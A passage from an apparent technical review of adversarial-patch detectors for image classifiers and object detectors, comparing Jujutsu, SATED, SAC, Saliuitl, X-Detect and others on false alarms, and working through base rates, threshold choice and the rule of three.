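| CelebA | faces, labelled by identity | 0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the subject. The box may contain the whole of a small object, such as a bird, but it contains only part of a patio or a face, and a part is seldom enough to transfer the label to another photograph. The box is also about three to four times as large as the patches it is meant to cover, so a small animal fits easily.

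In the clearest example, Jujutsu copied a Chihuahua from one photograph into a picture of a dowitcher, a wading bird, and the classifier again output the label "Chihuahua". That label was arguably right, since the second picture contained a Chihuahua. This transplant test shows that a region determines the label, but both patches and real objects can do that.

ImageNette's high rate may have another small cause. The dataset has only ten classes, so two randomly chosen photographs both belong to the same class as the original about once in a hundred times. If these pairs remain, the labels can match even when the copied region has no effect.

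Jujutsu has a second stage that corrects some of its false alarms. It hides some of the pixels in the box, repaints them with an image generator, and classifies the repaired picture. If the label stays the same, Jujutsu treats the image as clean, because repainting part of a real patch usually stops it from working. A Chihuahua, for example, usually still looks like a Chihuahua when partly repainted. The average results across the four datasets depend on how much Jujutsu repaints.

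| Share of the box repainted | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 3.33% | 95.9% |
| 25% | 0.12% | 37.9% |
| 50% | 0.42% | 91.8% |
| 75% | 0.72% | 95.8% |
| 100% | 0.71% | 95.9% |

Repainting the whole box removes nearly four fifths of the false alarms and reduces detection almost not at all. Repainting only a quarter of it removes even more false alarms, but most patches can then still force their label, and Jujutsu classifies them as harmless.

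On ImageNet, the full Jujutsu system raised false alarms on 1.74% of clean images. Chen and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 7.66% for SentiNet, an earlier detector that also copies suspicious regions into other pictures. SentiNet also found fewer of the attacks, 73% compared with 97% for Jujutsu.

These results apply only to attacks in which a single patch forces one chosen label on a classifier. A patch worn on the chest to hide a person doesn't force a label that could transfer to another picture. Jing and colleagues also point out in the PAD paper that saliency maps locate patches less accurately for object detectors, which predict boxes as well as labels.

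Braunegg and colleagues had also tried to identify patches from the protected model's behaviour. Faster R-CNN made 4,428 detections with a confidence above 0.3 in APRICOT's test photographs, 273 of them caused by patches. They scored each detection by how unusual its internal features were for its class, and by how much the predicted class changed when they randomly switched off parts of the network. Both scores helped to pick out the detections caused by patches, but the model's ordinary mistakes and unusual examples of real objects confounded the results. A strangely shaped suitcase, for example, can make a model uncertain even when there is no patch.

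### How SATED measures and corrects false alarms

*False Positives Matter* presents SATED, a detector that uses a multimodal large language model (one that takes pictures as well as text) to judge whether a suspicious region belongs in the scene. Jing and colleagues compare SATED with earlier detectors on six measures.

- The false-positive pixel ratio is the share of all flagged pixels that are not patch.
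- The false-positive image ratio is the share of images in which the wrongly flagged area is more than 10% of the correctly flagged area.
- Patch recall is the share of patches of which the detector covers at least half.
- Recalled mIoA is the average share covered among those patches.
- mIoU is the average IoU per image.
- mPrecision is the average share of the flagged area that is really patch, also per image.

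The first measure captures what SmIoU and NmIoU leave out, but the second is harder to interpret. A mask that extends just two pixels beyond each side of a 60 by 60 pixel patch flags 496 extra pixels, which is more than 10% of the patch's 3,600. The image then counts as having a noticeable false positive, just as it would if the detector had erased somebody's face. Every test image contains a patch, so neither ratio is a false-alarm rate on clean images.

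mPrecision mixes in misses. On one patch, 93% of the pixels that SAC flagged were correct, but its mPrecision was only 19%. SAC had flagged almost none of the patches, so images without any flag probably counted as zero.

SATED needs no training on patches. Its prompt describes a patch as a region that covers a limited area, serves to mislead a model, and has content and style that don't fit the scene. The language model, a version of Qwen2.5-VL, scans the whole picture for regions that match. For each candidate, it then identifies what the region shows and assesses how that relates to its surroundings. If it finds a connection, it has to reconsider whether the region is a patch. This step, which Jing and colleagues call semantic correlation analysis, is meant to keep the faces and shop windows from being flagged as patches.

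The model then writes an explanation, marks each remaining patch with a box and a point, and writes an instruction for removing the patches. A version of the Segment Anything Model turns the boxes and points into an exact mask. An image generator, FLUX.1-fill, then repaints the masked area according to the instruction.

The table gives results on three natural-looking patches: Ivysaur (a cartoon creature), a flower, and a picture called P1. Each cell gives the false-positive pixel ratio, then patch recall.

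| Detector | Ivysaur | Flower | P1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7.0% / 0.4% | 3.4% / 4.1% | 3.7% / 1.3% |
| Jedi | 75.4% / 7.1% | 80.1% / 5.2% | 59.4% / 0.3% |
| PAD | 56.9% / 56.5% | 61.5% / 55.2% | 58.8% / 71.0% |
| NutNet | 69.1% / 65.2% | 63.6% / 85.4% | 89.9% / 7.7% |
| SATED | 3.7% / 64.7% | 1.4% / 84.8% | 0.5% / 81.4% |

On the Ivysaur and flower patches, NutNet found about as many patches as SATED, but well over half of what NutNet flagged was background. SAC flagged little background, mainly because it flagged little overall. On all three patches, the image ratio was above 87% for PAD and above 95% for NutNet, but at most 4.9% for SATED.

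The flower also shows that the score on clean images is a poor guide to false alarms. On clean images, NutNet barely affected how well Faster R-CNN found people, with an AP of 97.0 compared with 97.1 without it. Under the flower attack, NutNet covered at least half the area of 85% of the patches, yet the AP was lower with NutNet (72.8) than without a defence (79.7). Its masks may also have covered parts of the people wearing the patches.

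SATED probably needs a lot of computation, since each image passes through three large models. Jing and colleagues used two RTX 3090 graphics cards but give no time per image, so it isn't clear whether SATED could keep up with a live camera. They also say that an attack designed against SATED had almost no effect, but they don't describe the attack or give its results.

### Does missing semantic understanding cause the false alarms?

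Jing and colleagues tested the semantic check by running SATED with and without it on four patches. They report the percentage of images affected, and each percentage corresponds exactly to a whole number of the 288 test images in INRIA-Person.

| Patch | False-positive pixels, without check | With check | Images with false positives, without check | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivysaur | 4.42% | 3.70% | 15 | 14 |
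| Shaymin | 6.73% | 2.51% | 11 | 7 |
| P2 | 2.13% | 1.52% | 6 | 6 |
| P3 | 3.25% | 1.22% | 5 | 1 |

The check lowered the pixel ratio every time, but it cleared only nine of the 37 affected images. SATED had most of its advantage over PAD even without the check. At most 6.73% of its flagged pixels were false, compared with more than 56% of PAD's on each of the three patches in the earlier table.

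The claim about semantics could still be right, since the language model recognises people and shop windows during its first scan and its prompt already includes an instruction to look for content that doesn't fit. But the comparison with PAD can't isolate the effect of semantics, because nearly everything differs between the two methods, including the model, the cue and the way of drawing the mask. A better test would keep the language model and remove all mention of meaning from the prompt.

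SAC is a problem for the claim. Every detector in the comparison found all the noise patches in CityScapes, a set of street scenes photographed from cars, so recall can't explain the differences in false alarms.

| Detector | False-positive pixels | Images with false positives |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 10.36% | 33.20% |
| PAD | 57.52% | 98.20% |
| NutNet | 65.82% | 100.00% |
| Jedi | 80.58% | 99.80% |
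| SATED | 0.42% | 0.00% |

SAC has no explicit step for judging what an object is or whether it belongs in a street. It was trained on noise-like patches, and when tested on similar ones it flagged far less background than PAD, NutNet or Jedi. Learning what patches look like can thus prevent many false alarms. So can learning what ordinary objects look like, as the joint training on APRICOT suggested seven years earlier. However, SAC has learned to recognize only patches like those it was trained on.

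Much of SATED's better protection of people comes from the repainting, so it is also weak evidence about what causes false alarms. Jing and colleagues tried SATED with a plain black fill, which PAD also uses, and measured how well YOLOv8n found people.

| Patch | PAD, black fill | SATED, black fill | SATED, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 87.5 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 70.7 | 83.8 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 92.6 |
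| P3 | 78.7 | 79.6 | 91.8 |

On P3, SATED with a black fill was less than one point better than PAD, and repainting added another 12 points. Most of the gain on P2 also came from repainting, but on OBJ and P1 most of the gain came before repainting.

### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Naturalistic patches are the hardest case for a detector that judges by meaning, because their content makes sense. A flower on a coat could be an attack or just part of the coat's design. SATED still found 85% of the copies of the flower patch, so it does not seem to clear everything that has a plausible place in the scene.

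In its explanation for one of these pictures, SATED described objects that "appear to be digitally added" and differ in style from the rest of the image. Jing and colleagues had in fact pasted the flowers onto the pedestrians by computer. A language model's explanation isn't always a reliable account of what determined its answer, but this one suggests that SATED may have responded to signs of digital editing rather than to the flowers themselves. A flower printed on a coat would share the fabric's folds, shadows and lighting, so those signs could disappear.

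SATED can work on printed patches. On APRICOT, it lowered the attack success rate to 2.25%, about the same as PAD. In 89% of the photographs, background made up at most 1% of the area it flagged. But APRICOT's patches are garish cards that volunteers placed around public spaces, so they look out of place in a way a printed shirt does not. Jing and colleagues also filmed several kinds of printed patches and show frames in which SATED marks them correctly, but they give no rates for these videos.

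SATED's tests also did not include harmless versions of the same pictures. A flower sticker that nobody has optimised can have the same meaning, style and poor fit with a coat as the adversarial one, so SATED would have no semantic reason to flag one and clear the other. Advertising has the same problem, since a beach poster in a railway station is a self-contained picture unrelated to the platform around it.

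Jujutsu's transplant test could in principle distinguish the two flowers, because only the adversarial one should make the classifier give other photographs the same wrong label. The test would still raise a false alarm if the harmless flower were large and clear enough for the classifier to recognise it in every picture.

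## What happens when an ordinary object appears beside a real patch?

A detector that finds a patch on a bare wall may mark the wrong area when a bright bag or poster is next to the patch. This can happen in three ways. The object can score higher than the patch, so that the system acts on the object alone. A single mask can grow to cover both. The box can also land between them, leaving part of the patch uncovered.

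### Competition

Suppose a detector gives a poster a score of 0.92 and the patch beside it 0.85. Both pass a threshold of 0.5, so a system that acts on every flag removes both and loses only a poster. A system that acts only on the highest-scoring region removes the poster and leaves the whole patch in place. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the patch has already passed it.

Some detectors assume that there is only one region to find. Themis looks for dense areas of strong activation inside the protected model and, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out, assumes that an image contains at most one patch. Jujutsu draws one box around the most salient point.

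Mask clean-up can have the same effect without any such rule. Jedi deletes scattered spots from its entropy map. If a patch leaves scattered spots and the hedge beside it leaves a dense block, the clean-up deletes the patch's spots from the map and keeps the hedge.

### Merging

Merging often starts with a step meant to repair broken masks. A common one is closing, which fills any gap narrower than a chosen width. If the detector flags a patch of 60 by 60 pixels and a bag of the same size 10 pixels away, closing can join them into a single mask of 130 by 60 pixels. Only 3,600 of that mask's 7,800 pixels are patch. Removal then erases the whole patch and the bag with it. The loss is much more serious when the neighbouring object is not a bag but the face of the person the patch was hiding.

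A general-purpose segmenter can also outline a patch and the shirt under it as one object. If a later step rejects regions of the wrong size, the detector may then miss the patch entirely. APEX, for example, can accept a segment only if it fills at most about a fifth of the crop, and a patch merged with a large shirt might exceed that.

### Displacement

A network that can't distinguish a square patch from a square object touching it may put its box between them. If the network is trained to minimise the squared error in the box's position, and the two squares seem equally likely to be the patch, the average of their positions gives the lowest expected error. A box there covers half of each square.

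The final box can also be displaced when the network proposes a well-placed one. Box detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for the same object. To remove duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU. Next to a look-alike, a box that covers part of both objects may score highest, and suppression then deletes the well-placed one. With a limit of 0.5 and boxes of equal size, the surviving box can leave up to a third of the patch exposed, as with the shifted box in the earlier IoU example.

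### The evidence is mostly pictures

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a detector marks the wrong area when a harmless object is placed beside a real patch and everything else is kept fixed. These errors are therefore known mainly from examples. In one example from the PAD paper by Jing and colleagues, a defence that looks for high-frequency areas erases edge lines instead of a natural-looking patch. In another, the heat map from an entropy-based defence barely separates the patch from the background.

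In *Fight Fire with Fire*, the defender makes objects and deliberately places them beside patches. The canaries described earlier are meant to disappear when a patch is near, and a second kind, woodpeckers, are meant to counteract the patch. In tests on three datasets with YOLOv8, changing the canary's starting form (elephant, zebra or giraffe) or its position (one of five) made little difference. These objects are optimised probes, so the result doesn't show what effect an ordinary object such as a handbag would have.

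A proper test would compare photographs of the same patch alone, with a harmless object beside it, and with that object farther away. For each photograph, it would report what fraction of the patch the detector flagged and what fraction of the flagged area was patch.

### SAC's completion step

SAC, the trained segmenter, fills out its rough mask to a square, using a formula precise enough to work out how a nearby object would affect that step. Liu and colleagues allow squares with sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels for COCO photographs, and up to 100 pixels for xView, a set of overhead images. They put only one patch in each test image.

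Completion helps when the rough mask has holes, because the pixels in them would otherwise stay in the picture. Liu and colleagues measured this benefit by attacking the whole system and computing the mean AP for the protected objects.

| Patch of 100 by 100 pixels | COCO | xView |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Segmenter trained on ready-made patches | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| Further trained on attacks against itself | 40.5 | 15.4 |
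| With completion added | 44.0 | 22.1 |

On COCO, most of the gain came from the extra training, and completion added 3.5 points. On xView, completion added 6.7 points, more than the extra training did.

The drawback is that SAC also covers pixels around the patch, because it blacks out every square that differs from the rough mask on at most a fraction $\gamma$ of the square's area. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the rough mask matches a 100-by-100-pixel patch perfectly. A square shifted sideways by 10 pixels differs from the mask on 1,000 pixels at each edge, or 2,000 in total, which is exactly the limit. The same holds in the other three directions, so SAC blacks out at least 4,000 pixels around a patch of 10,000. To limit this, Liu and colleagues start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it only until some square passes. If none has passed when $\gamma$ reaches its maximum, SAC treats the image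 as having no patch.

Now let the segmenter also mark an ordinary object. Write $m$ for the number of pixels it marks in the whole image and $o$ for the number of these inside a candidate square of side $s$. The square and the rough mask disagree on $m + s^2 - 2o$ pixels, so the square passes if

$$o \ge \frac{m + (1-\gamma)s^2}{2}$$

The maximum $\gamma$ must be below 1, because at 1 every square would pass even if the segmenter had marked nothing. A square can therefore pass only if it contains more than half of all the marked pixels in the image. This is not a problem when the image has one patch and no false alarms. But if the segmenter also marks a second object, even on the far side of the image, the square around the patch may no longer pass.

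The table works this out for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, assuming that the segmenter marks each object perfectly.

| What the segmenter marks | Lowest $\gamma$ at which a square passes | What completion covers |
|---|---|---|
| The patch alone | 0 | The patch |
| The patch and a touching poster of the same size | 0.50 | 150 by 100 pixels around both |
| The patch and a distant poster of 75 by 75 pixels | 0.44 | The poster only |
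| Two such patches far apart | 1.00 | Nothing, since $\gamma$ stays below 1 |

The touching poster is the worst case of merging, because the two marked areas form a strip of 50 by 100 pixels. Every 100-pixel square that contains the whole strip passes, and together these squares black out six times the area of the patch. In the competition between the distant poster and the patch, the detector selects the poster because it accounts for more than half of the marked pixels.

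If the maximum $\gamma$ is below the value in the table, no square passes and SAC assumes there is no patch. Liu and colleagues handle patches of unknown shape by combining the completed mask with the rough one, which also makes this failure less severe. The final mask then keeps the pixels that the segmenter marked, although any holes in the patch remain unfilled.

### Too much black in a driving simulator

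The ordinary object nearest to a hiding patch is usually the one it is meant to hide, so a defense that covers too large an area can hide the object itself, as the attacker intended. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, found results of this kind in CARLA, a driving simulator. They attached patches to the sides of 41 vehicles, each patch filling a quarter of the vehicle's box in the first view, and measured how well YOLOv5n found the vehicles.

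They compared SAC with PatchZero, which also locates patches with a trained segmenter but doesn't fill the mask out to squares. They trained each segmenter once on patches of random noise and once on adversarial patches. The table gives the AP for vehicles, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. EoT, SIB and UAP produce noisy patterns, while AdvCaT produces a mosaic-like pattern that blends into the surroundings.

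| Defence | No attack | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97 | 28.47 | 28.61 | 35.85 | 38.87 |
| SAC, trained on noise | 79.78 | 27.06 | 28.55 | 42.03 | 37.38 |
| SAC, trained on patches | 79.28 | 31.68 | 32.95 | 30.70 | 39.09 |
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 80.70 | 62.43 | 59.35 | 49.24 | 37.90 |
| PatchZero, trained on patches | 80.91 | 76.10 | 75.50 | 75.24 | 40.51 |

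Yang and colleagues attribute SAC's poor results to severe occlusion by its completion step. The comparison with PatchZero supports this, since PatchZero trained on adversarial patches scored more than 40 points higher than SAC under all three noisy attacks. But the two defences may also differ in their segmenters, so the gap may not be due to completion alone. Running SAC with completion switched off would have shown whether that step was responsible.

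In the UAP column, training SAC on adversarial patches lowered its AP from 42 to 31, below the 36 with no defence. This may be because the better-trained segmenter found more patches, which led completion to black out more of the cars. Perspective may make this worse, because a square on the side of a car doesn't look square from an angle.

SAC did much better on vehicles from EG3D, an image generator that can show the same car from different angles. Its AP was between 68 and 72 under the noisy attacks, compared with 9 to 20 without a defence. PatchZero scored higher, at 81 to 82. Completion therefore doesn't ruin every scene, and the harm it does seems to depend on how the patch and the object are positioned in the picture.

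AdvCaT caused a different failure. All four versions scored within two points of the score with no defence, including PatchZero, which had coped well with noise. The segmenters probably missed the camouflage, which left completion with no mask to repair. Local Gradients Smoothing, which needs no example patches, reached 51.

Yang and colleagues' own system, REIN-EAD, moves the camera and combines views from several positions instead of marking a region, so it can't work with a fixed street camera. Its AP stayed between 82 and 83 under all four attacks.

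### When the detector calls the patch a person

Two labels can also compete for the same region. In an appearing attack, a patch detector that also recognises ordinary objects may choose the wrong label.

This happened to Ad-YOLO in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. The table gives the AP for "person" under the appearing attack, where a high value means the attack succeeded.

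| Protected model | No defence | Ad-YOLO | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 35.43 | 35.13 | 18.23 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv3 | 23.36 | 25.84 | 24.07 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| YOLOv4 | 12.93 | 14.48 | 10.96 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SSD | 2.99 | 4.65 | 7.01 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.78 | 2.76 | 1.79 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Faster R-CNN | 10.59 | 13.25 | 6.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

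Ad-YOLO provided no useful defence. Zheng and colleagues explain that it detects people as well as patches, and it labelled the patch "person". The system masks only what Ad-YOLO labels "patch", so it left the patch unmasked and the attack succeeded. The patch was also made against YOLOv2, the network Ad-YOLO is built on, so it had a good chance of fooling Ad-YOLO too. NAPGuard stopped nearly every attack. Its only class is "patch", so it could not label the patch "person".

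The joint training that cut false alarms on APRICOT therefore has a weakness. Teaching a detector about ordinary objects helps it recognize that a kite isn't a patch, but it also lets an attacker try to make a patch that the detector labels as a harmless object.

Zheng and colleagues write that only Ad-YOLO did worse than no defence, but their own figures contradict this. On SSD, SAC raised the AP from 3 to 7, and DIFFender and Zmask raised it to about 12. On YOLOv2, Ad-YOLO actually lowered the AP by a fraction of a point.

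The perfect scores of PAD and NutNet should also be read with caution. The test pictures contain no people, so a defence that blacked out every image completely would also score zero. Both detectors tend to flag background, but doing so doesn't worsen their scores on this test.

### Many thresholds instead of one

Saliuitl and SpaNN, which come from the same research group, examine the clusters of active neurons in an early layer of the protected model at 20 thresholds, from zero to 95% of the strongest activation. They judge whether the image contains a patch from all the thresholds together, rather than choosing one threshold or one region. If a shop sign activates the neurons more strongly than the patch does, the patch's cluster still appears at a lower threshold.

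SpaNN stops there and raises an alarm. It never marks where a patch is, so it can't put a box in the wrong place, but it also can't show the system what to remove. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained it only on images with a single patch, then tested it on images with more patches. The table gives the share of ImageNet images judged correctly when the attacks were effective. Half of the images were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%.

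| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaNN | 96.7% | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |

Themis did slightly better than SpaNN on images with one patch, but little better than chance on images with four. It hides each suspicious area in turn and raises an alarm if the model's output changes. If there are two patches, the output may stay the same when one is hidden because the other still determines it. NAPGuard did better with more patches, probably because it needs to find only one of them to raise an alarm.

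For people in INRIA-Person, however, Themis's accuracy rose from 88% with one patch to 93% with two. The two patches were on the same person, and each had half the area of the single patch.

A second patch is only a rough substitute for a harmless object. If a poster is beside a single patch, hiding the patch should still change the output, whatever happens to the poster, so Themis might handle a poster much better than a second patch. A detector that keeps only the top-scoring region does equally badly in both cases.

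Once Saliuitl detects an attack, it removes the patch by working down from the highest activation level. At each level it discards isolated neurons, repaints the pixels that correspond to the remaining clusters, and runs the protected model again. In object detection, it adds any new objects to its earlier detections and stops when the area to be repainted reaches half the image. In classification, it also stops as soon as the label changes.

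*Saliuitl* reports the recovery rate, the share of successful attacks after which the defence restored the model's original output. It also reports the share of clean images on which the defence spoiled a correct output. The table gives the recovery rate first.

| Test | Saliuitl | NutNet | Jedi | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA-Person, one patch | 59.1% / 1.5% | 31.8% / 15.2% | 30.3% / 45.5% | 22.7% / 0.0% |
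| INRIA-Person, two patches | 38.7% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 4.8% | 19.4% / 45.2% | 6.5% / 0.0% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 88.7% / 0.7% | 90.9% / 6.8% | 81.0% / 9.9% | 92.9% / 0.4% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 85.4% / 0.6% | 90.9% / 9.2% | 67.5% / 10.8% | 17.9% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet, four patches | 84.4% / 0.9% | 90.4% / 9.0% | 60.3% / 9.2% | 9.5% / 0.7% |

On ImageNet, Saliuitl's recovery rate fell by only four points when the number of patches rose from one to four. NutNet, which checks each block of the image separately, was just as steady and recovered more, but it spoiled many more clean images. On INRIA-Person, Saliuitl's rate fell by a third when a second patch was added, though those rates are based on only 66 and 62 successful attacks. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, had higher recovery rates on that dataset, 65% and 60%, but often reported duplicate or non-existent objects.

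The researchers picked the best setting of each defence for each kind of attack, which an operator couldn't do without knowing the attack in advance. Patch shape also remained a problem, as Saliuitl's recovery rate fell to 51% when they cut the ImageNet patches into triangles.

Saliuitl's procedure, described in the paper's supplement, suggests that it would repaint a harmless object, such as a shop sign, before the patch if the object produced a stronger response. In object detection this does little harm, because objects detected before the repainting generally stay on the list, and the patch is repainted later, at a lower response level. Keeping earlier detections also makes the method unsuited to appearing attacks, because a falsely detected person generally stays on the list too.

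Classification is more vulnerable to an ordinary object that produces a stronger response than the patch. If the real subject of the photograph produces the strongest response, repainting that subject may change the label. Saliuitl would then stop and return the new label with the patch still in the picture.

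## How many alarms would be false in real use?

Researchers usually test patch detectors on sets in which at least half of the images contain a patch. A street camera might film for months before a patch comes into view. Even if the detector had the same error rates in both settings, a much smaller share of its alarms would be true on the street.

### From error rates to the share of true alarms

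Let $r$ be the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the base rate, which is the share of images in actual use that contain a patch. Out of $N$ images, $bN$ contain a patch, and the detector flags $rbN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ images are clean, and it flags $f(1-b)N$ of those. The share of alarms that are true is therefore

$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The table shows how many alarms would be false per million images, assuming a recall of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. These are roughly the averages that Chen and colleagues report for the first stage of Jujutsu.

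| Images with a patch | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 480,000 | 16,500 | 97% |
| 2.5%, as in the test mix suggested for APRICOT | 24,000 | 32,175 | 43% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96 | 32,997 | 0.3% |

This is only an illustration, because Jujutsu defends image classifiers and its rates would be different on a street camera. The base rates are also guesses, because nobody seems to have measured how often adversarial patches appear in front of real cameras.

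An alarm still raises the odds that the image contains a patch by a factor of $r/f$, about 29 here. But if the odds were 1 to 9,999 before the alarm, they are only about 1 to 344 after it.

When patches are rare, raising the recall barely changes the share of alarms that are true. If one image in 10,000 has a patch, raising the recall from 96% to 100% would leave that share at about 0.3%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Jujutsu's repainting stage lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.71%, and about 1.3% of the alarms would then be true.

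### The threshold depends on the base rate

Suppose a stricter threshold gave the same detector a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (invented figures). If one image in 10,000 contains a patch, the detector finds six more patches per million images at the looser threshold but raises about 32,000 more false alarms, or roughly 5,300 for each extra patch. If 2.5% of the images contain a patch, it raises only about 21 more false alarms for each extra patch.

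Whether that is worth it depends on what each error costs. Write $\Delta r$ and $\Delta f$ for the increases in recall and false-alarm rate that come with the looser threshold. The change pays off if

$$\frac{\Delta r}{\Delta f} > \frac{1-b}{b} \cdot \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

$(1-b)/b$ is 1 when half the test images contain a patch, and 9,999 when one image in 10,000 does. A threshold that gives the best results on an evenly mixed test set is therefore likely to be far too low for a camera that rarely films a patch, unless false alarms do almost no harm.

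### Ten frames a second

A camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still mean 36 false alarms an hour on average.

The 36 false alarms may not be 36 separate events, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so a poster that scores just above the threshold in one will probably do so in the next. All 36 could come from one bus with a brightly patterned advertisement that stops in view for 3.6 seconds, or from 36 different shirts spread over the hour, which would give a guard much more work.

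An operator might try to reduce false alarms by waiting for three flagged frames in a row. If the errors were independent, three false flags in a row would occur about once in three years. But if a falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about 29 of the 36 false flags would still be followed by two more.

Misses persist in the same way, because a patch that blends into a coat in one frame will usually blend into it in the next. The detector has a new chance of finding the patch only when something changes, such as the distance, the angle or the background. If misses were independent between frames, a detector that missed a patch in 10% of frames would almost never miss it for a full second.

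### What "no false alarms" proves

Some papers report no false alarms at all. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of getting none on $n$ independent clean images is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that such a result leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, no false alarms in 100 clean images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, a detector would have to process about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. The images also have to be independent and resemble those in actual use, so 30,000 consecutive frames from one camera would be much weaker evidence.

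*We Can Always Catch You* (Liang, Li and Huang, 2021) reports a result of this kind. Its detector relies on the observation that YOLO may detect a person wearing a hiding patch in part of an image but not in the whole. The detector starts from the block that YOLO rates most likely to contain a person, adds neighbouring blocks, and runs YOLO again after each step. Once YOLO finds a person, the detector expands the region towards the blocks with the highest entropy, where a patch is most likely to be. If YOLO then stops detecting the person, the detector raises an alarm.

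Liang and colleagues tested the detector on 100 images with patches and 100 without. Fifty of the patches came from an existing attack, and the other 50 were versions they had altered to get past a faster defence of their own. The detector caught 48 of the unaltered patches and 47 of the altered ones, and it flagged none of the clean images.

With so few clean images, the share of alarms that would be true in real use is almost completely unknown. Suppose again that one image in 10,000 contains a patch. If the actual false-alarm rate is 3%, about 0.3% of the alarms would be true, and if it is zero, all of them would be. Recall is less uncertain. With 95 of 100 patches caught, the actual recall is probably between about 89% and 98%.

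The detector takes about 1.5 seconds per image, so Liang and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the frames. One frame every two seconds is 1,800 an hour, so a 3% rate would mean 54 false alarms an hour.

They also argue that if YOLO finds a person in part of a clean image, it should always find them in a larger region too. That may be too strong, because YOLO might find a distant or half-hidden person in a tight crop but miss them in the full picture, even without a patch. A crowded square would therefore be a harder test.

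### A 0% rate in a shopping cart

Some shopping carts use a camera and an object detector to identify the products customers put in them. A thief could stick a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the detector classifies it as a carton of milk. Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) built *X-Detect*, a patch detector for this setting, and published the work in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2024.

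X-Detect identifies the product in two other ways and compares the answers with the protected model's label.

- The object extraction check cuts the product out of its background and looks for matching visual details in ten stored pictures of each product. The seven closest pictures vote on what it is.
- The scene processing check blurs, sharpens, darkens and otherwise alters the image, runs the protected model on each version, and adds up the probabilities.

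Each check raises an alarm if its result differs from the original label. Hofman and colleagues also combined the checks in two ways. A voting version adds the probabilities from both checks, while a two-tier version runs the object extraction check only if the scene processing check raises an alarm.

The test used 17 printed patches, 1,700 videos of patched products going into a cart, and 1,700 clean videos. The table gives the recall on successful attacks, then the false-alarm rate. The left column is for the Faster R-CNN model that the patches were made to attack, and the right column averages three models of other types.

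| Check | Model the attacker knew | Other types of model |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | 98% / 30% | 95% / 31% |
| Scene processing | 89% / 7% | 77% / 7% |
| Voting | 92% / 0% | 85% / 4% |
| Two-tier | 88% / 0% | 75% / 2% |

The paper's summary gives a 0% false-alarm rate, but this doesn't hold for the other types of model. The type of model matters even in clean videos, because X-Detect raises an alarm whenever its prediction differs from the protected model's, including when the protected model has misidentified a product.

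By the rule of three, a detector that raises no false alarms in 1,700 clean videos could still have a false alarm rate of up to 0.18%. If one product in 10,000 carried a patch, then with that rate and a recall of 88%, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be false and would fall on honest customers. The true rate may be even higher than 0.18%, because the dataset covers only 20 products and videos of the same bottle in the same cart aren't independent.

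Hofman and colleagues point out that a thief would probably take several items, and say this would exponentially improve the chance of exposing them. That is true only if each item gives the detector an independent chance, which is doubtful if the thief uses the same patch every time. Honest customers also buy several items. If the false-alarm rate were 2% per item and errors were independent, a customer with 30 items would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

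They conclude that shops that care most about their customers' experience would prefer the two-tier version, while those that put revenue first would prefer object extraction alone or voting.

### Combining two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of patches and falsely flag 2% of clean images, and that their errors are independent. For the last column, suppose also that one image in 10,000 contains a patch.

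| Rule for an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Either check | 1% | 3.96% | 0.2% |
| Both checks | 19% | 0.04% | 17% |

Acting on an alarm from either check misses few patches, but requiring both to raise an alarm is the only rule here that makes a reasonable share of the alarms true. If the two checks always erred on the same images, both rules would give the same results as a single check. An attacker who knows both checks can look for a patch that evades both, so the checks may miss more of the same patches in an attack than in an ordinary test.

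X-Detect's two-tier version comes close to requiring both checks to flag a video before raising an alarm. If the checks made errors independently, their false-alarm rates of 30% and 7% would combine to 2.1%, or about 36 of the 1,700 clean videos. Hofman and colleagues report no false alarms, so the two checks seem to have made their mistakes on different videos. On the other types of model, the measured rate was 2%, about what independent errors would produce.

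### The canary and woodpecker defence

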